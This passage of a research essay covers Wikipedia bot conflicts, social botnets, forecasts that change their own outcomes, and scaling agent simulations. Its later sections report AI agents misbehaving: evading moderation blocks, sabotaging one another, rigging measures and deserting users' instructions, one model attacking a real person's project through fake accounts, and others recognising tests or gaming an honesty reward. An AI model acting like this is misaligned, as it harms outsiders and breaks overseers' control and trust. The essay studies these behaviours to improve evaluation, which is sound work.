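Exchanges between bots were also more even. If bot i reverted bot j r_i times and bot j reverted bot i r_j times, then

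imbalance = |r_i − r_j| / (r_i + r_j),

reciprocity = turning points / (r_i + r_j − 1),

where a turning point is a revert followed by one from the other side. Six reverts that alternate between the two bots have an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 1. Six reverts by the same bot have an imbalance of 1 and a reciprocity of 0. Pairs of people were usually close to the second pattern, and pairs of bots were often nearer the first.

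Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meaning bots end up continuously disagreeing, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Newspapers reported these disagreements as bot wars. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the disagreement was surprising because Wikipedia's bots, unlike trading algorithms, all work towards the same goal.

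### Why most reverts were not fights

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis for seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. Only 1.5% of reverts belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. Half of all reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, a delay that would be unusual in a fight.

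This can be reconciled with the finding that bots reciprocate more than people, because Tsvetkova and colleagues added up each pair's reverts across all articles. If two bots repair links on thousands of pages, bot A may replace some of B's outdated links while B replaces some of A's on other pages. Added together, these repairs look like an even exchange lasting years, even though neither bot ever reverted the other back on the same page.

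Geiger and Halfaker used the short summaries that accompany edits to find out what the bots were doing. They wrote more than 60 text patterns that matched particular kinds of work, then checked random samples of the edits by hand.

| Kind of revert | Why one bot undoes another's edit | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between language editions | A title changed, or the links moved elsewhere | 49.4% | 95.5% |
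| Double redirects | Editors renamed an article and later changed it back | 45.2% | 1.8% |
| Protection notices | A temporary lock on editing expired | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Identified fights | The bots had opposing instructions, or one had a bug | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| Other labelled work | Various, including edits labelled only as reverts | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Unclassified | Unknown | 1.1% | 2.6% |

A redirect is a page that forwards readers from an alternative title to the article. When editors rename an article, its old redirects point to another redirect, and bots repair them. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Because this restored the earlier text exactly, it counts as one bot reverting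 another, even though both bots ran the same code and any disagreement would have been between the two editors.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of reverts between bots are real conflict, counting every fight, every unclassified revert and every edit labelled only as a revert. Their preferred estimate is about 0.5%, which counts only those cases where the same two bots reverted each other on the same page within 180 days.

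The lower estimate is probably too low. On English Wikipedia, the researchers identified about 3,400 reverts as parts of fights, but only 1,722 met the extra conditions. Counting all of them would raise the overall share to about 0.8%. Real conflict was rare by any of these figures. Reverts between bots were at most 1% of bots' edits to articles, so even the 4% estimate amounts to at most one edit in 2,500.

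The classification has other weaknesses. Owners write the summaries in advance, so a malfunctioning bot's summaries can fail to match its edits. Both researchers are veteran Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. That helped them interpret the edits but also gave them a stake in the answer. They knew the English edition best, which may be why they found so many more fights there than in German. Both studies match whole versions of a page, so they miss a fight if another editor's change survives in between, and they probably undercount conflict on busy articles.

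### Links between languages

The largest category of reverts came from the way Wikipedia stored links between language editions. Each article used to keep its own list of links to the same topic in other languages, so a topic covered in 100 languages needed 9,900 links, 99 on each page. When editors of one edition changed an article's title, bots had to update the other 99 pages. If the editors changed it back, the bots had to update all 99 again, and each update could count as a revert. Tsvetkova and colleagues add that editions had slightly different naming rules, which may have led bots to disagree about the right link.

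Wikidata, a central database for all the editions, replaced these lists with one record per topic, so a new title required one change instead of 99. In February 2013 Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German branch, asked permission for his program Addbot to delete the old lists. The Bot Approvals Group discussed and approved the request, and Shoreland sought approval from other editions too. Over 20 days in March, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia.

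Addbot was cleaning up after a reform that removed the main reason for bots to revert each other, but the measure in the original study would rank this cleanup as the worst bot fight ever recorded. In English articles alone, reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. On Chinese Wikipedia they fell from 19,089 to 196 over the last three of those years. As a warning sign, the count would have caused the most concern in the year the problem was being solved. Researchers who score a simulation by how often agents undo each other's work also risk mistaking cleanup for conflict.

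Tsvetkova and colleagues noticed that link bots dominated their results and said that the conflict had probably ended with Wikidata. Much of the press coverage omitted this.

### The real fights

Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits, for mundane reasons. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot, which ran every month or two, shortened such links, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before someone noticed and Mathbot's owner fixed the problem. A two-week record would usually have contained at most one exchange, too little to reveal a pattern.

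In another case, editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator gave the new name to one bot, Cydebot, but forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, relied on. RussBot moved the articles back and Cydebot moved them again, until RussBot's owner spotted the problem. Both bots worked correctly, but their instructions no longer matched. The same mistake could easily cause conflicts between AI agents with different owners.

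The fastest fight began in July 2016, when a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and CyberBot II deleted them again. The bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article. Throughout the fight, CyberBot II's edit summaries described its edits as rescuing sources.

These cases support the original study's most general claim, that harmless programs can undo each other's work for years without anyone intending it, but they don't support the idea that such conflicts were widespread on Wikipedia. The claim that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate is also wrong, at least for the English edition, although its approval process didn't prevent every clash.

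Geiger and Halfaker report that Wikipedia's editors had already found and settled every real conflict the two researchers examined. But a conflict that nobody noticed would have left no discussion to find, and could be among the unclassified reverts. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later study by Newcomb and Mangane, adds little on this point. It followed four bots for three weeks in January 2019 and found no conflict between bots, but it counted only reverts made within 24 hours, which excludes slow exchanges like Mathbot's. It did find that RonBot had malfunctioned on 7 January, putting many footballers in the wrong category. Users reported the error, and the bot's owner seems to have begun repairs two or three days later.

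### Agents that skip approval

This system works for bots whose owners come forward. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had written several articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes how the agent then published blog posts complaining about its treatment. According to Gizmodo, Wikipedia adopted a rule on 20 March against using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with narrow exceptions. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, warned in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent can operate unchecked 24 hours a day.

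OpenAI's agents also ignored the approval process. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that they made potentially malicious edits intended to turn a citation tool into a way to fetch data from other sites. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting pages in June on the small German wiki that the agents used as a message board, and that one agent posted a workaround for the others. An administrator can stop a script from editing by blocking it, but an agent that looks for a way around the block is harder to govern, so Wikipedia's success with approved scripts is weak evidence that the same rules will control agents.

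### Bots that hide

Bots on social media often pose as people and can do so for years. Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, found more than 350,000 accounts that posted random quotations from Star Wars novels. The accounts dated from 2013 and were still active when the researchers reported them in January 2017. A very large population can therefore escape notice for over three years even when all its bots are of a single type.

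Long-term records show groups of bots working together, often by design. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016) followed 130 Twitter bots for 35 weeks. One account wrote posts and hardly ever shared anyone else's, while a core group of bots shared that account's posts widely. The botnet grew throughout the period. *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) traced botnets over three years, as some appeared, some changed and others vanished.

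Platforms cause part of this turnover. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) studied bots that pushed fake topics onto Turkey's trending list. Twitter purged them seven times, each time locking or removing at least 2,000 bots in a month. Many of these bots posted only their fake trends, so a short sample taken between attacks could have missed them. Few simulations include anyone who removes agents on this scale or operators who replace them.

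People also pass on what bots post. *Down the bot hole* (2020) found that in the year before the 2018 US midterm elections, about a third of people's retweets on the subject repeated material from bots. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) found that 71% of bots' retweets repeated other bots, though not necessarily because bots preferred each other, since they also produced much of the material. Under a stricter definition of a bot, 45% of people's retweets also repeated bots.

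### How uncertain detection is

All these figures depend on deciding which accounts are bots, and small error rates can badly distort an estimate of how bots interact. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the people. It flags 45 bots and 95 people, so only 32% of the flagged accounts are bots. If accounts interact at random, only about 10% of the exchanges between two flagged accounts involve two bots (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Real botnets are more tightly connected than that, which raises this share. But some detectors use an account's connections as evidence that it is a bot, so a finding that detected bots connect mainly with one another is partly circular.

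*Social Bots* (2023) reports that detectors such as the widely used Botometer are less accurate on accounts that differ from those in their training data. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) traces such limits to crude sampling and labelling, and cites research that found many real people among the accounts labelled as bots. Public tools also give conflicting results about which accounts are bots.

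The problem has worsened since language models arrived. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) found that a language model can help bots evade older detectors, and notes that X, formerly Twitter, has withdrawn the access that academics used to collect data. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that no public, manually labelled dataset of confirmed language-model bots existed as of June 2026. Its own labelled accounts date from 2017 and 2018.

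Researchers have found some language-model bots because the bots' operators were careless. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes 1,140 Twitter bots, named fox8, some of which had posted the phrase "as an ai language model". The bots followed one another in a dense cluster. The chance that any one bot had replied to any other was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% in a group of other accounts that had used the phrase, but each bot had still replied to only about two of the others on average. The study will have missed bots whose operators filter out such phrases, and those bots may behave differently.

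Platforms built for agents avoid most of this uncertainty, although it is still unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook people directed. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a site like X where every user is a language-model agent with a memory. Agents influenced one another and tended to connect with similar agents, as people do, and 31% had shared at least one toxic post. This is better evidence about language-model agents than the older Twitter records, but Chirper.ai's agents have no human audience to deceive.

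### What a record adds to a simulation

Anyone could reproduce the Mathbot conflict in a few minutes with two short scripts. The simulation would show that the rules conflict, but not that the conflict would last 30 months because nobody was looking. A researcher writing both scripts would also be unlikely to create the conflict by accident, as two independent owners did. Repair times help determine how many faults are active at once, and only a long record of real maintenance can show how much they vary. Mathbot's fault lasted more than 200 times as long as CyberBot II's four-day exchange on its worst page.

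Such records have no control group, however. No second Wikipedia ran the same bots without an approval process, so nobody can say how many conflicts between bots the process prevented. It is also hard to tell how much Wikidata and better governance each contributed to the fall in reverts after 2013. The records mostly leave out operators' intentions as well. Wikipedia has edit summaries, approval requests and bot owners who answer questions, but operators of social-media bots seldom explain what they are trying to do.

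Most of these bots also couldn't change their tactics. FrescoBot and Mathbot kept making the same two edits for two and a half years, while the language-model agents in Anthropic's translation conflict turned to sabotage within hours.

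## How simulations change the systems they describe

A study of Mathbot and FrescoBot would have changed either bot's edits only if an owner had read it and rewritten the script. Studies of language-model agents can affect their subjects in more ways. A developer may retrain the model, owners may change the agents' instructions, and later models may learn about the experiment from their training data. This reflexivity, in which a published finding or forecast changes the behaviour it describes, complicates any comparison between laboratory and field because the deployed agents may have changed since researchers simulated them.

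### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began, but the people who spread it could point to the collapse as proof. In a footnote, Merton names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that fails because it changes people's behaviour.

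Warning people about a behavior in AI agents could make that behavior more or less common. A report that agents cheat on a marketplace may lead owners to tell their own agents to cheat first, or it may lead the marketplace to add checks that stop the cheating.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) asks whether a public forecast can still be correct when people react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the answer. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people have reacted. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous and bounded.

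Let P be a published forecast of the failure rate, and R(P) the rate that results from publishing it. Both lie between 0 and 100%, so R(P) − P can't be negative when P is 0 or positive when P is 100%. If R has no jumps, the difference must be zero somewhere in that range, and the forecast at that point is correct. For example, suppose agents would fail 30 times per 1,000 tasks without a warning, and developers prevent one failure for every two forecast. Then R(P) = 30 − 0.5P, measured in failures per 1,000 tasks. A forecast of 30 would be correct only if it stayed secret, while a published forecast of 20 is correct because it leads developers to prevent ten of the 30 failures.

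Safety measures can easily make the number of failures jump when a forecast crosses a threshold. If a developer installs a safeguard only when the forecast exceeds ten failures, and the safeguard cuts failures from 30 to two, no public forecast is correct. Any forecast above ten leads to two failures, and any other leads to 30.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to know R to find it, and R includes how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) adds that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

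Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, from those who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. Agents that follow the majority resemble the depositors, so publishing a forecast of which opinion will win among them could help that opinion win.

The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship that holds under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change how they make decisions. The surrogate policies used in the largest naming games have this weakness because each is a table of a model's choices under one set of payoffs. If the penalty for a mismatch rose from 50 points to 500, the model might choose differently, but a simulation based on the old table would not show the change. Researchers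 can rerun the model under the new rules, which is much easier than rerunning an economy.

### When repeated responses settle down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data it has influenced. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

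Retraining is certain to reach a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Retraining minimises a measure of error called the loss. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle.

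If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ equals β, and the condition is ε < 1. Suppose a laboratory publishes each period's failure rate as its forecast for the next, and developers respond. The table shows failures per 1,000 tasks for a weak response, R(P) = 30 − 0.5P, and a strong one, R(P) = 50 − 1.5P, with a minimum of zero.

| Period | Weak response (ε = 0.5) | Strong response (ε = 1.5) |
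|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 19 | 17 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 30.1 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 50 |

With the strong response, developers add too many safeguards after a bad report and remove too many after a good one. From the eighth period, the rate alternates between 0 and 50. A forecast of 20 would be correct in both columns. A correct public forecast can therefore exist even if the laboratory never reaches it by publishing its latest figure.

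A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's chance of landing heads rises with the forecast. When both of the example's parameters are 0.2, a forecast of 75% is stable because it produces heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% produces heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable. A forecaster who wants only a low error therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

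The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This is doubtful for agents because owners who have learned from one incident will behave differently the next time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a proof by Farina and Perdomo that a random mixture of successive models can be stable even when responses are strong. But their method needs many deployments, and each one could expose the public to a faulty model.

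### How a finding reaches deployed agents

Operators can respond fastest to a simulation's findings. An update to Moltbook's instruction file, for example, can reach nearly every active agent within half an hour, while retraining a model and moving customers to it usually takes months. A new prompt may therefore make the findings out of date long before a new model appears.

A frightening report can raise the average failure rate by driving careful users away. Suppose 900 careful owners have agents that fail at 1% of tasks, and 100 careless owners have agents that fail at 10%. If every agent attempts the same number of tasks, the average failure rate is 1.9%. If half of the careful owners leave, the average rises to 2.6%, although the total number of failures falls by about a quarter. Other users may imitate what they read, as agents in the DeepMind swarm did when they found false proofs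 in the library.

Published transcripts can also enter the training data of later models. Those models might learn that agents in such situations usually misbehave, or they might learn to recognise the experiment, and these two effects could shift test results in opposite directions. The effects on users and training data are plausible, but I would not estimate the size of either. Keeping text out of training is hard even inside one company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some training runs accidentally trained on models' written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

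### Conflict across model generations

Anthropic's translation conflict shows how much a result can change between models. Three copies of one model had to convert the same program into different languages, and at first none of them knew about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to interfere with one another's work, block one another's access and disguise their own activity.

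Anthropic sorted the 120 episodes for each model by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, all the agents agreed to a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most conflicts within two hours, while the two older models left dozens unresolved after four hours.

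Agents that reached a truce could still behave badly. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked the others out before reversing course and making peace. In several others, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language worked best, and one agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own version. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, so those users might not have considered the outcome a success.

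The experiment can show that a warning based on one model may not apply to its successor, but not how developers respond to such warnings. Mythos 5 entered service in June 2026, about two months before Anthropic published the results, so publication can't explain its high truce rate. Earlier internal tests might have influenced its training, but Anthropic reports no retraining in response to the experiment. General improvements in reasoning or alignment could also explain the difference. A fair test would be to train two versions of one model, only one with lessons from the experiment, and compare them on conflicts neither had seen.

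### What developers have changed

There are few clear public examples of a simulated agent population leading to a product change. Developers don't have to explain why they changed a model, so if Emergence World or the DeepMind swarm prompted a change, the public might not know.

The best-documented changes followed incidents on the real internet. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during another organisation's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported that Mythos 5 had attacked people outside one of AISI's tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs.

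Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some stayed closed until people could review them. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

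These changes mainly affected testing and training rather than the products customers were using. They were made because single agents had escaped, not because of a forecast about a population of agents. Anthropic later used simulation to test one explanation for the escapes. It trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be cheated, and the model attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

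### Agents that recognise a test

Agents can also respond to a simulation while it is running. AISI published its investigation of the July attack in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Instead, it tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real person, whom it described as simulated, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

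The researchers replayed the episode without internet access and edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was real. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person. Asking an agent about its intentions is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

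AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
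| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The later Claude models appear to behave much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Suppose a model attacks in 61% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspected a test in 2% of runs, it would attack in about 60% of all runs, like Mythos 5. For suspicion alone to lower the attack rate to 1%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. Measuring the attack rate in runs with no sign of suspicion would help check whether suspicion explains a low rate, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

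The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in an assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic and AISI counted different actions, so the 30% doesn't contradict AISI's 0.3%, but it does make it hard to believe that the problem has almost disappeared.

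A score of zero can also have other causes. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacks are easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

An agent that believes its world is simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world, which can push results the other way. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling the target simulated, and OpenAI found that models in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic reasoned that they were in a simulation.

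Agents recognizing that they are being tested may be a bigger problem in groups. If each of 30 agents independently has a 2% chance of suspecting a test, the chance that at least one will is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). That agent could then tell the others. Copies of one model tend to notice the same clues, which would lower this figure but make it more likely that many agents notice at once.

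Testers can try to make their simulations more convincing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. Greater realism may help only until developers train the next model, especially if transcripts from the new environment become public.

### Telling a good warning from a false alarm

Suppose a simulation forecasts 100 failures a month, the developer adds a safeguard, and three failures occur. The forecast may have been right and the safeguard effective, or the true rate may always have been three and the safeguard did nothing. We can't tell which from the low count alone. Similarly, the collapse of Merton's bank didn't show that the rumour had been true.

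One solution is to give the safeguard to a random half of the agents first. The unprotected half should then have about 50 failures in a month if the warning was right, and one or two if it was a false alarm. This requires tolerating some failures so that they can be counted, and it works badly if agents in one half affect those in the other.

Training a model to pass a safety test can make a pass weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a new test and a safe one has a 90% chance. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to about 95%. If training on that test raises an unsafe model's chance of passing to 80%, a pass raises the probability to only about 53%.

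Anthropic saw something like this in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. When Anthropic later added a monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid teaching models to evade it.

If a developer changes a model after a warning and the new version passes the published test, the result has at least four possible explanations. The table shows how further evidence would ideally distinguish between them.

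| Explanation | Old model on an unpublished test | New model on an unpublished test | New model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning was right and the fix worked | Fails | Passes | Few failures |
| The first failure was an artefact of the published test | Passes | Passes | Few failures |
| The developer trained the model only to pass the published test | Fails | Fails | Many failures |
| The new model recognises tests | Fails | Passes | Many failures |

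These comparisons require records that developers and laboratories must start keeping before they publish a warning. The laboratory needs a dated forecast that states how many agents it covers, which models they run on and what would happen if nobody responded to the warning. Developers and platforms need dated logs of changes to models, prompts and rules, with the reason for each. They also need to keep old models available and record whether the test or its transcripts entered training data. Finally, they need to count failures in deployed systems and the tasks in which failures could have occurred.

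The last column matters because even careful testing before release can miss problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview went through a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside Anthropic, but that its most concerning behaviour appeared only during that wider use.

Full transcripts also help, because AISI needed a detailed record of the July attack to replay it. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers see the complete transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. A laboratory could protect its tests similarly by publishing the finding, keeping some scenarios private and posting a hash of them so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered them. It would still need a steady supply of new scenarios, because a developer that runs the model being tested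 may be able to see the scenarios used.

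## Methods for extrapolating from small populations to large ones

A laboratory that publishes a forecast about a million agents, with a specific date attached, has probably run fewer than a hundred. Researchers can try to account for this difference in scale by calculation, by simulating a larger population with little compute, by adding a margin for error, or by letting the real population grow slowly enough that they can learn from it.

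### Fitting a trend across group sizes

The cheapest method is to run one experiment at several group sizes, fit a formula to the results and use it to calculate the outcome for a larger group. Physicists call this finite-size scaling. It requires a measurable outcome, at least four sizes, and enough runs at each size to tell a trend from chance. A common formula is

y(N) = y∞ + aN^(−b),

where y(N) is the outcome with N agents, y∞ is the value it approaches in a very large population, and a and b describe how it gets there.

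Suppose agents fail at 18% of tasks in groups of 10, 14% in groups of 20, 12% in groups of 40 and 11% in groups of 80. The drops are 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. Each drop is half the previous one, which means b = 1. The remaining drops (0.5, 0.25 and so on) add up to 1 point, so y∞ is 10%. The formula 10 + 80/N fits all four results exactly and gives a forecast failure rate of 10% for a million agents.

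Now suppose that the agents share a server with room for 500 of them, and that any others fail at everything.

| Agents | Forecast | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11% | 11% |
| 500 | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 95.5% |

More runs with 80 agents would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong forecast, because the overload is exactly zero below 500 agents.

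The choice of formula can also make a forecast wrong when there is no threshold. Itkin studied EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models play households, by replacing the language models with simple substitutes fitted to the decisions of a DeepSeek model. The correlation between unemployment and inflation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. If it kept strengthening by the same amount each time the number of households doubled, it would pass −1, the lowest possible value, at about 52,000 households.

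Itkin also recommends checking first that the outcome depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent had been praised for reproducing Okun's law, the link between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.918. When households decided at random whether to work, the correlation was −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. A trend fitted to that correlation would therefore provide no information about language models.

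A more elaborate form of finite-size scaling varies a second quantity, x, along with the group size. Researchers look for a critical value x_c and two exponents, c and d, that make the results for every group size fall on one curve, F:

y = N^(−c) F((x − x_c)N^d).

If they succeed, x_c is the point at which a very large population would change its behaviour. Itkin tried this on the Minority Game, in which players win by choosing the less popular of two options, and recovered the known critical value to within 13%. But the method assumes that x_c stays the same as the group grows, so it is unsuitable when growth weakens something the agents need, as when long lists make it harder for a model to follow the majority.

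In that case, researchers do better to measure the mechanism. For example, Itkin estimated that the majority force β falls below 1 at about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for Llama 3.3 70B, although Itkin doesn't vouch for the exact numbers. The same approach would work for the heavy-tailed network whose contagion threshold is 1/(2N^(1/3)). A trick that spreads at a rate of 0.02 would die out in every group of up to about 15,600 agents, so researchers who fitted a trend to smaller groups would predict that it always dies out. If they had measured the spreading rate and how contacts grow with the population, they could calculate the threshold size without running a group that large.

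### Simplified agents in very large populations

Several teams have simulated very large populations directly by reducing the computation each agent needs. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a social network similar to X. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates daily life in a city, and *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version. *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates changes in public opinion with up to ten million agents. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Light Society, a system that also simulates changes in public opinion, with up to a billion agents.

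| System | Agents | Length | Computing | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 1 million | 60 steps, or three simulated hours | Up to a week on 24 A100 chips | Small model; most agents rarely act |
| AgentSociety | 10,000 | 5 million interactions, about one simulated day | Nearly 8 minutes a round in the fastest test, using DeepSeek-V3 online | Few messages between agents |
| AgentSociety, larger version | 30,000 | Ten rounds of five simulated minutes | About 4 minutes a round on 24 A800 chips | Small model; very few messages |
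| APS | 10 million | 8 rounds | 1/381 of the model calls in a full run | Most answers estimated from similar agents |
| Light Society | 1 billion | 100 rounds | About 400,000 model calls per topic, all made beforehand | A lookup table replaces the model |

These simulations involved less interaction between agents than their headline numbers suggest. In the million-agent OASIS run, an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting at each of 60 steps, so about 55% of ordinary agents would never have acted (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). In AgentSociety, each agent had about 492 interactions a day, but 466 were requests for information about the city and only nine were messages to other agents. In the larger version, 30,000 agents used the messaging system about 71 times in five simulated minutes. Simulations with so little interaction are poorly suited to studying contagion.

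Size still made a difference in OASIS. When shown false posts, a group of 100 agents showed no sign of herding, but in a group of 10,000, posts that started with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement than the others. Yang and colleagues also compared simulated and real sharing of 198 posts and found an error of about 30%. Each case involved only 100 to 700 users, so the comparison can't show how accurate the simulation is with a million.

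Before the first round, APS sorts similar agents into groups. In each round, it asks the model for the decisions of a few agents in each group, always including the most unusual agents, and estimates the rest from the queried agents most like them. It then queries a random sample of the estimated agents and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the total. For example, if the estimates put support for an option at 40% and the sample shows that they are five points too low, APS reports about 45%. It doesn't correct the individual estimates, so agents in the next round still respond to neighbours whose estimated opinions may be wrong.

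Light Society shows that simulating a huge population can give precise but inaccurate results. In five runs with a billion agents, the share holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of its average. Its lookup table comes from a small program trained to imitate Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Guan and colleagues found that such programs can misjudge how often people change their minds. On whether AI will cause mass unemployment, five candidate programs were off by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points, an error that adding agents can't reduce. The billion agents also share 10,000 personal profiles, so about 100,000 agents have the same one.

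Itkin offers a rule for when simple substitutes become more accurate as the population grows. If all N agents respond to the same public number, such as the inflation rate, the substitutes' error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If agents belong to communities that each see a different version of events, the error depends on the number of communities, and adding agents to existing communities doesn't reduce it.

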